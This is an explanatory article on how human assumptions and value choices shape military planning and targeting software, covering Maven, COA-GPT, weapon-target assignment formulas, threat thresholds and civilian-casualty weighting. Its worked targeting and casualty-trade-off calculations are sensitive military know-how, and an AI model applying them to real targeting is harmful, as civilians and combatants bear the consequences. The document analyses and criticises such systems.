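# Human design assumptions in military planning and decision-support software

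## What does military planning software do, and who shapes it?

Military planning software helps a headquarters decide what its forces should do next. It gathers reports and maps, drafts possible plans, estimates how each would turn out and ranks the results. Most of it is a type of decision-support system, software that analyses data and offers assessments, options or recommendations to the people who decide. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems back to the 1970s in its survey of the very different kinds of software that militaries now call AI.

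Before a program can rank two plans, someone has to decide what makes one plan better than another. Someone also has to decide how fast a column of trucks moves, or what the enemy does on seeing one, before the program can estimate a result. Engineers, contractors and staff officers make many of these decisions months or years ahead, and most of them will be far from the headquarters that eventually uses the plan. The difficulty with this whole class of software lies in how strongly those decisions affect the plan, and whether the officer who signs the order can see or undo them.

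### The four planning steps

A course of action is a candidate plan that specifies which units do what, where, when and why. If a battalion is running short of ammunition, for example, one course of action for its headquarters is to send a convoy of ten trucks tonight by the northern road, with an escort, to arrive before the morning attack. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026), a South Korean proposal for automating this work, divides planning into mission analysis, then the development, analysis and selection of courses of action. National procedures divide planning differently (the US Army's military decision-making process has seven steps), but they include the same four activities.

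In mission analysis, the staff establishes what the higher headquarters wants, what the ground is like, what forces and time it has, and what it may not do. US Marines call the equivalent step problem framing. A chart in the Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* lists the step's results, including an approved mission statement and the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired result. The chart also lists analyzing assumptions as a staff task, so the paper process at least gives officers a place to write down what they are taking for granted. Software at this stage merges sensor feeds, picks out vehicles in images, summarizes long orders and reports, and builds a picture of where the enemy is and what it will probably do. Park and colleagues warn that the later steps depend heavily on that forecast. If it is wrong, a plan that looks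 sound on the screen can fail and put troops at greater risk.

Next the staff drafts several courses of action. A program can search through combinations of units, routes and timings far faster than a planning team can, and the US Air Force has experimented with software that does this. People enter the rules that determine which options count as feasible. If the road database holds only roads rated for heavy trucks, no draft will use a farm track that local drivers know about, and an officer reading the drafts has little reason to suspect that an option is missing.

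Analysis means testing each plan against a simulated enemy before it is carried out. Staffs have long done this by wargaming, with officers playing the enemy. Software uses a combat model, a set of equations or rules that predicts the result of a fight, and can run the same plan hundreds of times with small variations to estimate delays, losses and ammunition use. It can also play the enemy. At the NATO exercise Steadfast Deterrence 2026, the alliance's Maven Smart System automated the scripting and responses of the opposing forces, according to Major General Ruprecht von Butler in the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). The range of possible responses still had to be configured by people.

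In the last step, selection, the software scores and ranks the options, and a commander picks one, which may not be the top-ranked. Park and colleagues describe this step as selecting the most effective course of action while minimising risks. These two aims often conflict, because the plan that achieves the most is frequently not the safest, so choosing a plan requires deciding how much extra risk a gain in effectiveness is worth.

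Headquarters go through these steps repeatedly. The US Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, on how a division plans in large-scale combat, matches them to a cycle of meetings: a daily update brief works as a small mission analysis, a plans working group develops courses of action, a plans update brief gets them approved, and short daily orders put them into effect. Software that feeds this cycle therefore shapes decisions every day, and one day's output can become part of the next day's input. The process also had problems without software. A US Army handbook on the decision-making process was written partly to reverse bad trends that observers saw in training exercises, and it stresses that the commander has to take part. A fair judgement of planning software has to compare it with tired staffs working from slides, who bring their own assumptions.

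### A convoy, two roads and two kinds of decision

The convoy shows the difference between a design assumption and a value choice. Suppose the northern road is a 120-kilometre dirt track with a 2 per cent chance of losing a truck. The southern road is longer but paved, and takes six hours with a 0.5 per cent chance of losing a truck. The design assumption is that trucks average 30 kilometres an hour on dirt, so the northern route takes four hours. The value choice is to count each percentage point of risk as one hour. The software adds this to the travel time and picks the route with the lower total. North scores 4 + 2 = 6 and south scores 6 + 0.5 = 6.5, so it recommends north.

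The speed of 30 kilometres an hour is a design assumption, a belief about the world that the program's calculations rely on. Someone can test it by driving the road. If rain has cut the speed to 20 kilometres an hour, the northern route takes six hours, its score rises to 8, and the recommendation should be the southern route.

Treating one hour as equal to one percentage point of risk is a judgment about what matters and how much, so no test drive can show that it is wrong. A commander who cares more about the trucks and their crews might count each point as two hours, which gives 8 for the north and 7 for the south. With these numbers, the recommendation changes to the southern route once a point of risk is worth more than an hour and twenty minutes. The officer sees "northern route recommended" and cannot learn from it anything about the rain or the exchange rate.

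Technical assumptions and value choices can overlap. For example, leaving the convoy's danger to a village on the northern road out of the calculation simplifies the model, but it is also a value choice because it gives that danger zero weight. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Better data can correct a false assumption about speed, but a dispute over how much one goal should count against another has to be settled by someone with the authority to decide.

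### Rules, optimisation, simulation and language models

The oldest planning aids use rules written by experts. A rule might require an escort for any convoy of more than eight trucks that passes within ten kilometres of known enemy artillery. Wood and colleagues describe early systems as intricate decision trees, or chains of yes-or-no questions, to which developers gradually added more knowledge of the field. Park and colleagues say rule-based systems are easy to interpret and consistent with doctrine, an armed force's official teaching on how to fight. Anyone with access can read the rule, but they can't learn from it why the threshold is ten kilometres, and the officer who chose that number may have retired.

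Mathematical optimisation replaces the chain of rules with a search for the best score. The developer writes an objective function, the formula that scores each plan, and constraints, the limits that no plan may break. To assign units to tasks, for instance, let x(i,j) equal 1 if unit i takes task j and 0 otherwise, and let c(i,j) be the hours, fuel or expected losses that pairing involves. The program looks for the values of x that make the sum of all c(i,j) · x(i,j) as small as possible, while giving every task exactly one unit and no unit two tasks. Ten units and ten tasks already allow 3,628,800 assignments, which are too many for a staff to compare by hand but easy for a computer to handle. The program finds the best assignment under that formula, but if the formula does not describe what the commander wants, solving it more accurately does not help.

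A simulation moves an imagined battle forward in small steps and records what happens. Some simulations represent each soldier or vehicle separately. Park and colleagues cite models of small-unit combat that include leadership, morale and training, so their developers had to express morale as a number. Machine learning can also be used inside a simulation. In reinforcement learning, a program plays the same kind of battle thousands or millions of times and adjusts its behaviour towards whatever earns the highest reward. The program develops its own tactics, but people write the simulator and define the reward, and a tactic that exploits a flaw in either will score well until someone tries it in the field. Learned systems are also harder to interpret than written rules. Park and colleagues note this criticism of models that go straight from raw data to an output, and consider it a serious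 concern where officers must justify their decisions.

Language models are trained on large amounts of text and follow instructions to produce text such as order summaries, draft briefings and lists of possible courses of action. Wood and colleagues say only that developers advertise them for such work, but Park and colleagues cite reports that the US military has used Claude, the language model of the American company Anthropic, within Maven to analyse intelligence and help prioritise potential targets. A language model does not need an explicit formula for a good plan. Its leanings come from the text it was trained on, the developer's later training and the wording of the request, so they are much harder to locate than a number in a file.

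Real products mix these methods. According to Wood and colleagues, who draw on the company's own description, the American company Palantir's data platform MetaConstellation combines image recognition, text analysis and questions in plain English with alerts triggered by rules that the user sets. They argue that a criticism of one type of system does not automatically apply to another. In planning software, this caution applies even within a single product, because one part may use a rule that an officer can open and change while another relies on millions of training examples.

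### Developers, integrators and users

NATO's version of Maven involves several organizations. Palantir developed it. According to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) completed the purchase on 25 March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations. The platform also supports language models from the French company Mistral and the American company Meta, so their engineers are indirectly developers too.

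The integrator works between the developer and the user, fitting the system into a military organisation by connecting its data, setting permissions and building the tools that staffs use every day. At NATO much of this falls to Task Force Maven, which AFCEA's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* describes as a team of eight led by two US Army officers. Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* reports that the task force's director, Colonel Arnel David, wrote that more than 50 applications went into the system in 2025. He also mentioned improvements to the data ontology, the scheme that fixes which kinds of things the software can represent and how they relate. If an ontology includes a bridge and its load limit but not the town that gets its food across it, no calculation based on that ontology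 can account for the town.

Users shape the software as well. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that operational staffs reconstruct the process built around Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Language models further reduce the difference between user and developer. On GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose AI platform, staff can build agents, which are programs that carry out a series of tasks from instructions in ordinary language. An official counted 100,000 of them in April 2026 (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). By June, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office put the number in the hundreds of thousands (CDAO, 2026). The platform's version of the language model Grok includes reusable "playbooks" meant to capture and spread institutional knowledge (Lopez,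 *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*), but these can just as efficiently spread one planner's habits to colleagues who have never met that planner.

### From advice to action

A weapon that selects and attacks targets applies force itself once someone switches it on, whereas a decision-support system produces information that a person must act on before it has any effect. Wood and colleagues treat the two separately, and within decision support they also distinguish processing intelligence from nominating targets.

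Whether a program is an adviser's tool or part of a weapon depends on what people do with its output. For example, a program might produce a ranked list of artillery targets. At first, an officer studies each entry, checks the imagery and rejects some. As the list grows, the officer approves it in blocks of twenty. Later, the headquarters decides to send each block to the guns unless somebody objects within two minutes, and eventually it removes that chance to object. The program is then part of a weapon, although its code has not changed.

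Writers on military automation describe these arrangements by the human's place in a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human "in" the loop, the system fires only after a person approves. With a human "on" the loop, it fires unless a person stops it. With a human "out of" the loop, it acts and no person can intervene. These terms describe a person's power to approve or stop an action, not how carefully the person uses it, so an officer who approves recommendations in blocks of twenty without reading them is still formally in the loop.

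In planning, the same officer can be in the loop at one step and out of it at another. Software might generate forty courses of action and discard thirty-seven using a rule the commander has never seen. A commander who then chooses carefully among the remaining three is fully in the loop for that selection, but no human was in the loop when the software discarded the others.

Maven is close to this boundary because it serves both planning and targeting. Stanley said it helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. That is about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. The figure gives an idea of the pace that human review now has to match, though it doesn't show how long anyone looked at a given target, since many people worked in parallel.

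### Adoption in late 2026

In the United States, Maven is the system closest to operational planning. *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that by April 2025 US combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American operations in a region or field, already relied on it heavily to share and analyse planning data. According to James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026).

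GenAI.mil is much larger and further from the battlefield. The Pentagon launched it in December 2025 for back-office work and other tasks. It first offered Google's language model Gemini, and since August 2026 it has also offered Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Mazol said in September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, about half a million of them nearly every day. Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported an official's figure that does not fit Mazol's total. Both numbers come from officials who are promoting the platform, and neither is a count of plans made with it. The department lists planning among the uses of its ChatGPT version, but only for unclassified work, and "planning" could mean preparing an exercise or organizing an office move. Mazol said the department will also put the most advanced commercial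 models on its secret and top-secret networks, which would be a more consequential step.

NATO's Maven reached what the alliance calls full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, and NATO's military headquarters announced this on 30 June. The milestone means that Maven met the requirements of Allied Command Operations, but it does not measure how well staffs plan with the system. Maven separately won security accreditation for NATO's classified network. At the end of November, Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* still referred to an "initial" capability, which NATO's account contradicts. It also quoted Colonel David, who said that the generals and admirals were convinced but his mid-ranking peers wanted to stick with PowerPoint.

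The planned US Autonomous Warfare Command would bring the American military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Its approved mission concerns building and sustaining unmanned forces and does not mention planning software, so it belongs with weapons rather than planning tools. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that an internal memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for a first working capability. Creating the command requires legislation. The command still matters for planning because more drones mean more orders that go to machines, which will not question a doubtful plan before carrying it out.

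Much less is public about other countries. Britain, like the other 31 NATO allies, has access to NATO's Maven, and its Ministry of Defence announced a partnership with Palantir in September 2025 that covers military planning and targeting. China's government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that intelligent warfare was on the horizon, but it releases nothing comparable to the American user counts. In South Korea, Park and colleagues, some of them from the defence ministry and the state's weapons research agency, have published a design but no results from a working system. They found it hard to assess how mature such systems are in any country, because militaries keep the details secret.

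## How do goals and trade-offs become numbers in a plan?

Commanders rarely state goals in a form that a program can calculate with. "Take the crossing quickly and keep losses low" doesn't specify how many vehicles the commander would accept losing to save an hour. The program in the convoy example treated an hour and a percentage point of risk as equal. Similarly, in much planning software, someone gives each factor a weight and the program adds up the weighted results.

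Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, published a small test bed that generates invented battle plans and scores each one with the objective function

q = 0.5e − 0.3c − 0.2r

where e is the plan's effectiveness, c its cost and r its risk. With these default weights, a plan can take on two and a half extra units of risk for each extra unit of effectiveness and keep the same score. The invented scenarios range from suppressing air defences to a humanitarian evacuation, and the paper gives one set of defaults, although a commander running an evacuation might well want risk to count for more. Vidra and colleagues do not offer the program for real operations, and they warn that the score may favour plans that experts would reject. They also found an embarrassing bug. The program stored the user's choice of how to frame a scenario but never used it,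 so changing that setting changed the plans by exactly nothing.

Omitting a factor, such as the danger to the village in the convoy example, can matter more than how the other factors are weighted. *IFPV* (2026), a system in which several AI agents draft and check plans, first ranks plans by a weighted sum of five scores, each between 1 and 5, for path smoothness, threat avoidance, resource consumption, tactical coordination and the feasibility of engaging the targets. None of these scores rewards a plan for sparing a village. Park and colleagues propose comparing plans on probability of success, estimated damage rates and reliability. The damage rates would count a wrecked town only if a developer defined damage that way.

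### Assigning weapons to targets

Air defence has a well-studied version of this problem. Several objects are approaching, the defender has a limited number of launchers, and a program has to decide which launcher fires at what. Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, state the basic form as

minimise Σ_j V_j · Π_i (1 − p_ij)^x_ij

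Here j numbers the targets and i numbers the launchers. V_j is the value of target j, and p_ij is the chance that launcher i destroys target j. The program sets x_ij to 1 if launcher i fires at target j and to 0 if it does not. Launchers that do not fire at target j contribute a factor of 1, because their exponent is 0, so the product is the chance that target j survives everything fired at it. Multiplying this chance by V_j and adding up over all targets gives the total value that the defender should expect to get through. For each launcher, the x_ij must add up to 1, so that it fires at exactly one target.

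Suppose a single launcher faces a cruise missile with a value of 10 and a drone with a value of 6. It has a 0.5 chance of hitting the missile and a 0.9 chance of hitting the drone. Firing at the drone removes 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 points of expected value and firing at the missile removes 10 × 0.5 = 5.0, so the program picks the drone. If someone raises the missile's value to 11 and nothing else changes, firing at the missile removes 5.5 points and the program picks it instead. The program's choice changes when the missile's value rises above 10.8.

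Pytlak and colleagues take the target values as given, as most mathematical work on weapon-target assignment does, and focus on solving the problem faster. Recent methods can handle more than 10,000 weapons and targets. *Weapon-Target Assignment Problem with Interference Constraints using Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2019) gives every target the same value in one calculation to simplify the analysis. This is harmless in a mathematics paper, but a fielded program that kept the setting would give a decoy the same value as a bomber.

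Even the word "value" is ambiguous. Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, calls the same quantity the target's "cost". A cheap drone heading for a power station has a low value if the number is its price, and a high value if the number is the damage it could do.

The form of the formula is also a choice. Norkin also describes a version that maximises the chance of hitting every target and doesn't use the target values. Suppose there are two interceptors, each with a 0.5 chance of a hit, and two targets worth 10 and 1. To minimise the expected surviving value, the program's best plan is to fire both interceptors at the target worth 10, which leaves 3.5 points instead of the 5.5 left by firing one at each target. But firing one at each is the best plan for maximising the chance of hitting both.

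Norkin then shows two ways to account for the cost of the weapons. The first adds that cost to the score as a penalty. In the example with the cruise missile and the drone, if holding fire is allowed and someone sets the penalty at 5.5 points per interceptor, the best score comes from not firing at all. The second sets a budget as a constraint. Norkin also uses a constraint for targets that the defender must almost certainly hit. Requiring a 95 per cent chance of hitting a target, when each shot has a 50 per cent chance, commits five interceptors to it, however few that leaves for the other targets.

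### When does an object count as a threat?

Before a program can assign a weapon to an object, the object has to be on the target list. Pytlak and colleagues describe an earlier step, threat assessment, which calculates a probability from what the object seems to be and how it behaves, such as its path and its distance from the defended area. Someone must decide how high that probability has to be before the program treats the object as a threat.

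Let p be the probability that the object is hostile. If the crew treats it as a threat, it will be wrong with probability 1 − p, and the expected cost is (1 − p) · C_false alarm. If the crew ignores it, the expected cost is p · C_miss. Treating it as a threat is the cheaper choice when p · C_miss is greater than (1 − p) · C_false alarm, and rearranging gives

p > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss)

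A warship's crew may consider missing a missile nine times as bad as firing at something harmless. The threshold for treating an object as a target is then 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.10. Near a busy airport, a false alarm could mean shooting down an airliner. If that is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold rises to 0.90. With the same sensor data, an object with a 30 per cent chance of being hostile is a target for the warship but not near the airport.

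A threshold of 0.10 also means that an object just above it is harmless about nine times in ten, though the officer may see only a red symbol. Engineers can check whether objects that the program rates at 30 per cent turn out to be hostile three times in ten. But the weight given to a missed threat relative to a false alarm is a value choice, like the convoy's exchange rate.

### COA-GPT and its score

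*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), from the US Army Research Laboratory, was one of the first experiments in which a language model drafted courses of action. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and a related model that could also read a map image. They did not train either model further, but put all the necessary task information, including some army doctrine, in the instructions.

The short doctrine listed six forms of manoeuvre, such as envelopment and frontal attack, and four offensive and three defensive tasks. It included the rule that commanders use these manoeuvres to orient on the enemy, not on terrain. The instructions also required each plan to be "acceptable", meaning that it balanced cost and risk against the advantage gained, but they gave no figure for that balance.

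The test battle, Operation TigerClaw, ran on an adapted map in the science-fiction strategy game StarCraft II, with game units altered to behave more like tanks, infantry and aircraft. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river by its bridges, destroy all hostile forces and seize an objective called Lion East. Most of the seventeen enemy units held fixed positions, an assumption that made planning easier. COA-GPT gave each friendly unit a single order for the whole battle, either to move to a point and fight whatever it met or to attack a specific enemy unit.

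The system is designed for a commander to read a draft and ask for changes in ordinary language. To make the comparison fair, Goecks and Waytowich replaced this conversation with two fixed instructions. The first told both friendly aviation units to attack the enemy's aviation unit directly. The second sent only the scout unit to the bridge called Bobcat and split the other ground units into two groups to advance on both enemy artillery units. The "human feedback" in the results is therefore these two prewritten instructions, which contain a good deal of the tactics.

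Each version of the system produced five plans, and the researchers ran each plan ten times. They scored the battles as follows:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| A friendly unit advances over a bridge | +10 |
| An enemy unit is neutralised | +10 |
| A friendly unit retreats over a bridge it had crossed | −10 |
| A friendly unit is lost | −10 |

Without feedback, the text-only version of COA-GPT scored higher on average than all the earlier AI methods, one of which needed 112,000 simulated battles of training. COA-GPT wrote a plan in seconds. Feedback raised the scores and made them less variable. The best version scored 3.4 per cent below a human expert who controlled the units with mouse and keyboard throughout the battle. The expert also lost the fewest units and destroyed the most.

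COA-GPT's plans lost more friendly units than the other methods did and destroyed only about as many enemy units. Goecks and Waytowich attribute the higher losses to the single order at the start. If the published list of points is complete, the text-only version's lead over the earlier AI methods must have come from more units crossing the bridges or fewer turning back. A unit that crosses a bridge and is then destroyed scores zero, the same as one that never moved. The list gives no points for seizing Lion East, the purpose of the mission.

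Civilians do not appear anywhere in the experiment. The mission text describes only friendly and hostile forces, the terrain text describes a river and four bridges, and every listed unit belongs to one side or the other. The doctrine, the two feedback instructions and the score also leave civilians out. The omission is understandable in a laboratory prototype built on a game, and Goecks and Waytowich never claimed to measure civilian harm. But they conclude that the plans align closely with a commander's intent, and a real commander's intent would normally include not destroying a town near a bridge.

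Major Vincenzo Gallitelli of the Italian Army (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, compares COA-GPT's score with the body counts that the Pentagon under Robert McNamara used to measure progress in Vietnam. Units there inflated the figures to please their superiors, and a later study found that only 2 per cent of American commanders thought the count a good measure of success. Gallitelli objects that the score gives losses a fixed and symmetric value and leaves out collateral damage, so a plan could score well in a battle but harm the wider campaign. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, a test of language models on military decisions, also warn that rewarding enemy casualties or captured ground alone risks repeating old mistakes of attrition warfare.

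The comparison with Vietnam is limited because COA-GPT's simulator counts losses accurately, whereas the officers in Vietnam had a reason to lie. Gallitelli's criticism about missing items applies best to COA-GPT, since even accurate counts leave out whatever is not measured.

### What a civilian death costs in a score

An invented example with the same kind of points shows how leaving out civilian deaths can affect the choice of plan. Plan A destroys 8 enemy units, loses 3 friendly units and kills 20 civilians. Plan B destroys 6, loses 2 and kills 2 civilians. If each enemy unit destroyed adds 10 points, each friendly unit lost subtracts 10, and civilian deaths don't count, plan A wins with 80 − 30 = 50 points to plan B's 60 − 20 = 40.

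If the score also subtracts c points for each civilian death, plan A scores 50 − 20c and plan B scores 40 − 2c. Plan B scores higher when 18c is more than 10, or when c is above about 0.56. At that threshold, 18 civilian deaths count as much as one lost friendly unit. A commander who thinks 18 civilian deaths are worse than losing one unit should prefer plan B, and one who disagrees should prefer plan A. A staff that picks plan A without software has also accepted a value of c below about 0.56, if these are the only things it cares about.

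A plan can always offset a penalty by scoring enough points elsewhere. With a penalty of 1 point per civilian death, plan B leads plan A by 38 to 30. If plan A destroyed one more enemy unit, it would score 40 and lead again, with the same 20 people dead. A constraint of at most 10 civilian deaths would rule out plan A no matter how many enemy units it destroyed.

Constraints have a different weakness, because the program ignores differences between plans that stay within the limit. If the limit is 20 deaths, plan A passes, and the program treats 2 deaths the same as 20 unless the score also contains a penalty for deaths. A limit also implies an exchange rate between points and deaths, even if nobody writes it down. Here, whoever sets the limit at 10 gives up 10 points to spare 18 people. The developer can combine the two methods, with a penalty for every death and a ceiling that no score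 can override. Running the program at several ceilings, as Norkin proposes for weapon budgets, would at least show the commander how much each one lowers the score.

### Reported casualty limits in Gaza

The best-known dispute about such numbers concerns Israel's bombing of Gaza after October 2023. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, reported six Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of a program of that name, which marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to the investigation, the army knew that about 10 per cent of the markings were errors, or some 3,700 people if that rate held throughout. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike.

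Some of the officers also described preset limits on civilian deaths. They said that in the first weeks of the war the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative, and that it several times approved more than 100 for a senior commander. These limits were reportedly army policy rather than a software developer's setting, but they have the form of a planning constraint. Because they vary with rank, they also put a value on the target.

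The argument resumed in September 2026 with the documentary *NAZA*, whose title is Israeli military shorthand for collateral damage. Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, say their film shows a calculated and intentional killing of civilians. The army disputes this. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* reports that trained air force and legal officers take part in targeting decisions, and that the air force sometimes diverted missiles in flight when civilians appeared. The newspaper says that when the army sets a formula for how many civilian deaths per Hamas official are acceptable, the formula is never meant to produce automatic approval. The army also complained that it could not answer specific allegations because the film-makers had not shown it the film.

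The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* adds that the army's published procedures forbid a strike if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. It also notes that in Abraham's own 2024 investigation, an officer said each bombing was still subject to a collateral damage check. Both sides therefore agree that the army estimates civilian deaths before a strike, and the army, in its reply as the newspaper reports it, accepts that such formulas exist.

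The army and the officers disagree about how officers used the number. A limit can forbid strikes above it while still requiring someone to judge whether a strike below it is justified. It can also become permission for any strike below it, even if the written rule is the same. The army describes the first use, while the officers' account of 20-second checks suggests that in some periods practice may have come close to the second. Outsiders cannot settle how often that happened, because the officers are anonymous and the army has not released records of individual strikes.

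A limit on deaths per strike also doesn't limit the total. At 15 deaths per strike, a thousand strikes could kill 15,000 civilians without any of them breaking the limit (this is arithmetic, not an estimate of what happened). In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) makes the related accusation that AI gave mass bombardment the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions. Staying within such a limit doesn't settle whether a strike was proportionate, which is a legal judgement.

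### One scale or several?

The case for putting a number on a civilian death, which many people find obscene, is that planners make the trade-off anyway, and people can read, compare and challenge a written number. Gallitelli could criticise COA-GPT's values because Goecks and Waytowich published them. Without a common rate, one staff might accept ten civilian deaths to save a vehicle while another refuses to accept two, and nobody would notice the difference.

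Fixed numbers also stop people from adjusting the scale afterwards to suit a favourite plan. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well language models analyse a mission, froze its scoring weights before each run. A critically important finding earns 9 points and a critically harmful mistake loses 9. The paper says partial credit "must not offset" such a mistake, but a weighted sum does offset it. In the paper's worked example, a brief with one such mistake and everything else right still scores 0.44 out of 1. The paper therefore reports the number of these mistakes separately, since a single one can matter more to a commander than its weight reflects.

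Exact weights do not always matter. In MA-Bench, counting every item equally puts the twenty models in almost the same order. But in the two-plan example, a small change in the weight around 0.56 reverses the result. A staff can check how much the exact weights matter with sensitivity analysis, which varies a number to see whether the answer changes.

People often confuse two objections to using a single scale. One is that some factors cannot be measured. Gallitelli cites a 1988 US Congress publication for the claim that leadership, morale and tactical competence cannot be quantified, although he also calls metrics indispensable for working out what forces a task needs. Better methods of measurement might weaken this objection.

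Trade-offs can be hard to put on a single scale even when the things being traded are easy to count. Suppose a commander cannot say whether plan A or plan B is better. If the two were exactly equal on one scale, a tiny improvement to plan A, such as one more destroyed truck, should settle the matter, but for most people it would not. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, and many of them conclude that some options cannot be ranked on a single scale. A defender of numbers can reply that the commander does have a rate for trading one goal against another and is merely unsure of it, as someone may be unsure which of two distant hills is higher. This reply works well for fuel against time. It is less convincing for deaths, because no measurement could show the commander what the right rate is.

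Software can keep goals separate instead of combining them into one score. *Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2025) treats surviving targets and weapons used as two separate objectives in its weapon-assignment test. A program of this kind discards only those plans that another plan beats or equals on every objective. It would discard a plan C that destroys 5 units, loses 3 and kills 6 civilians, because plan B is better in all three respects. It would keep both plans A and B, and a person would have to choose between them. *WARBENCH* similarly scores tactics and legal compliance separately.

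This kind of filter can leave a short list. In the test bed of Vidra and colleagues, about two plans in eight survived on average, though the number usually grows as designers add objectives. When a commander approves a course of action once a day, showing civilian deaths in their own column is better than adding them into a total, and a ceiling on those deaths can still rule out the worst plans. This approach is much harder to use at the pace of targeting in Operation Epic Fury. A headquarters working at that speed will want a rule fixed in advance, and any rule that decides between plan A and plan B contains a rate for trading one objective against another.

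## How do assumptions about the battlefield and the enemy get in, and why do they last?

The two plans in the scoring example had known results. A real program has to predict each plan's losses and civilian deaths before scoring it, using a model of the ground, the two forces and what happens when they meet. Even if the objective function weighs civilian deaths exactly as the commander would, the program can pick the wrong plan if its model places the enemy on the wrong hill.

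### Combat power and Lanchester's square law

Software for large operations usually can't represent every soldier. Park and colleagues describe the usual shortcut, which is to divide the terrain into hexagons or squares, show each unit as a military symbol and give it a combat-power index, a single number meant to reflect the unit's weapons and branch of service.

Someone has to choose the ratings behind that number. If a tank counts as 1 and an armoured troop carrier as 0.4, a battalion with 30 tanks and 20 carriers has an index of 38. Unless a developer adds a factor for training, the index is 38 whether the crews have trained together for two years or one week.

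A combat model turns the strengths of the two sides into losses. The best-known equations for this come from Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer who published them during the First World War. Let A and B be the number of units on each side, and let a and b be the number of enemy units that one unit of side A or side B destroys per hour. Then

dA/dt = −b · B

dB/dt = −a · A

Each side's losses per hour depend on how many enemy units are shooting at it and how effective each one is. Multiplying the first equation by a · A and the second by b · B makes their right-hand sides equal, so a · A² − b · B² stays constant throughout the battle, which is Lanchester's square law.

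Suppose 100 units fight 70 equally effective ones until one side has none left. The constant is 100² − 70² = 5,100, so the larger side finishes with √5,100 ≈ 71 units. It loses 29 units and destroys 70, because its advantage grows as the other side's fire weakens.

The smaller side wins if b/a is greater than (100/70)², or about 2.04. Suppose the 70 units are dug in on a ridge, and the software multiplies their effectiveness to account for this. With a multiplier of 2.0, the attackers win with 14 units left. With 2.1, the defenders win with 12 left. Field trials are probably not precise enough to distinguish between those two multipliers.

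The choice of equation is also a design assumption. The square law assumes that every unit can see and fire at the enemy, that survivors switch to new targets at once and that nobody retreats. If both sides instead fire blindly into an area, each shell is less likely to hit anything as the targets thin out. The quantity that stays constant is then a · A − b · B, which is Lanchester's linear law. Under this law, the battle between 100 and 70 equally effective units leaves 30 survivors instead of 71, and the smaller side needs to be only 1.43 times as effective to win. That difference might well affect whether a commander asks for reinforcements.

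### The South Korean design, step by step

Park and colleagues' design shows how software can work out the enemy's strength and position before any simulated fight begins. It builds a picture of the battlefield in four stages that follow US Army doctrine for preparing intelligence, then tests plans against that picture.

The software starts with data the army has accumulated over the years rather than live reports. It uses these data to mark out the area of operations and the neighbouring areas that could affect it, and to describe how the enemy generally organises and deploys. It also takes in hospitals and cultural heritage sites at this stage, although none of the criteria later used to choose a plan covers them.

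The second stage is a detailed terrain map with separate layers for high ground, rivers and roads, obstacles, key terrain and the routes forces could approach along. The software then adds rain, temperature and wind. Park and colleagues consider this well within current technology, since military and commercial digital maps already combine such layers.

In the third stage, the program places the enemy on the map. Reconnaissance rarely finds every unit, so the program starts with an enemy template, a standard picture of how an opposing force deploys according to its own doctrine. In the paper's example, command posts stand on high ground along the main axis of attack, and artillery sits on reverse slopes, the sides of hills that face away from the other army. The program adjusts the template to fit the real hills and adds the enemy units that sensors or scouts have found. A generative model,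 which learns from examples to produce new ones, then estimates the positions of the rest. The finished map shows observed units in solid lines and estimated ones in dashed lines.

The program then drafts several courses of action for the enemy, estimates how likely and how dangerous each one is, and selects the most likely. Park and colleagues suggest that the model that drafts friendly plans could also do this, if developers have trained it on enemy doctrine. Using one model for both sides would save work, but if the model never generates a particular manoeuvre for its own side, it could omit that manoeuvre from the enemy's list too.

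Planning begins once the map is finished. In the paper's example, a battalion must secure Hill 500 and a road called Route 1. The ridges run across the battalion's path, which helps the defenders, while the road runs in the direction of the advance. The staff estimates that the enemy has two companies and a platoon in front, with an understrength company behind them. The program drafts several plans for taking the hill and simulates each against the most likely enemy course of action. It then compares the plans on probability of success, expected losses and reliability, and recommends one.

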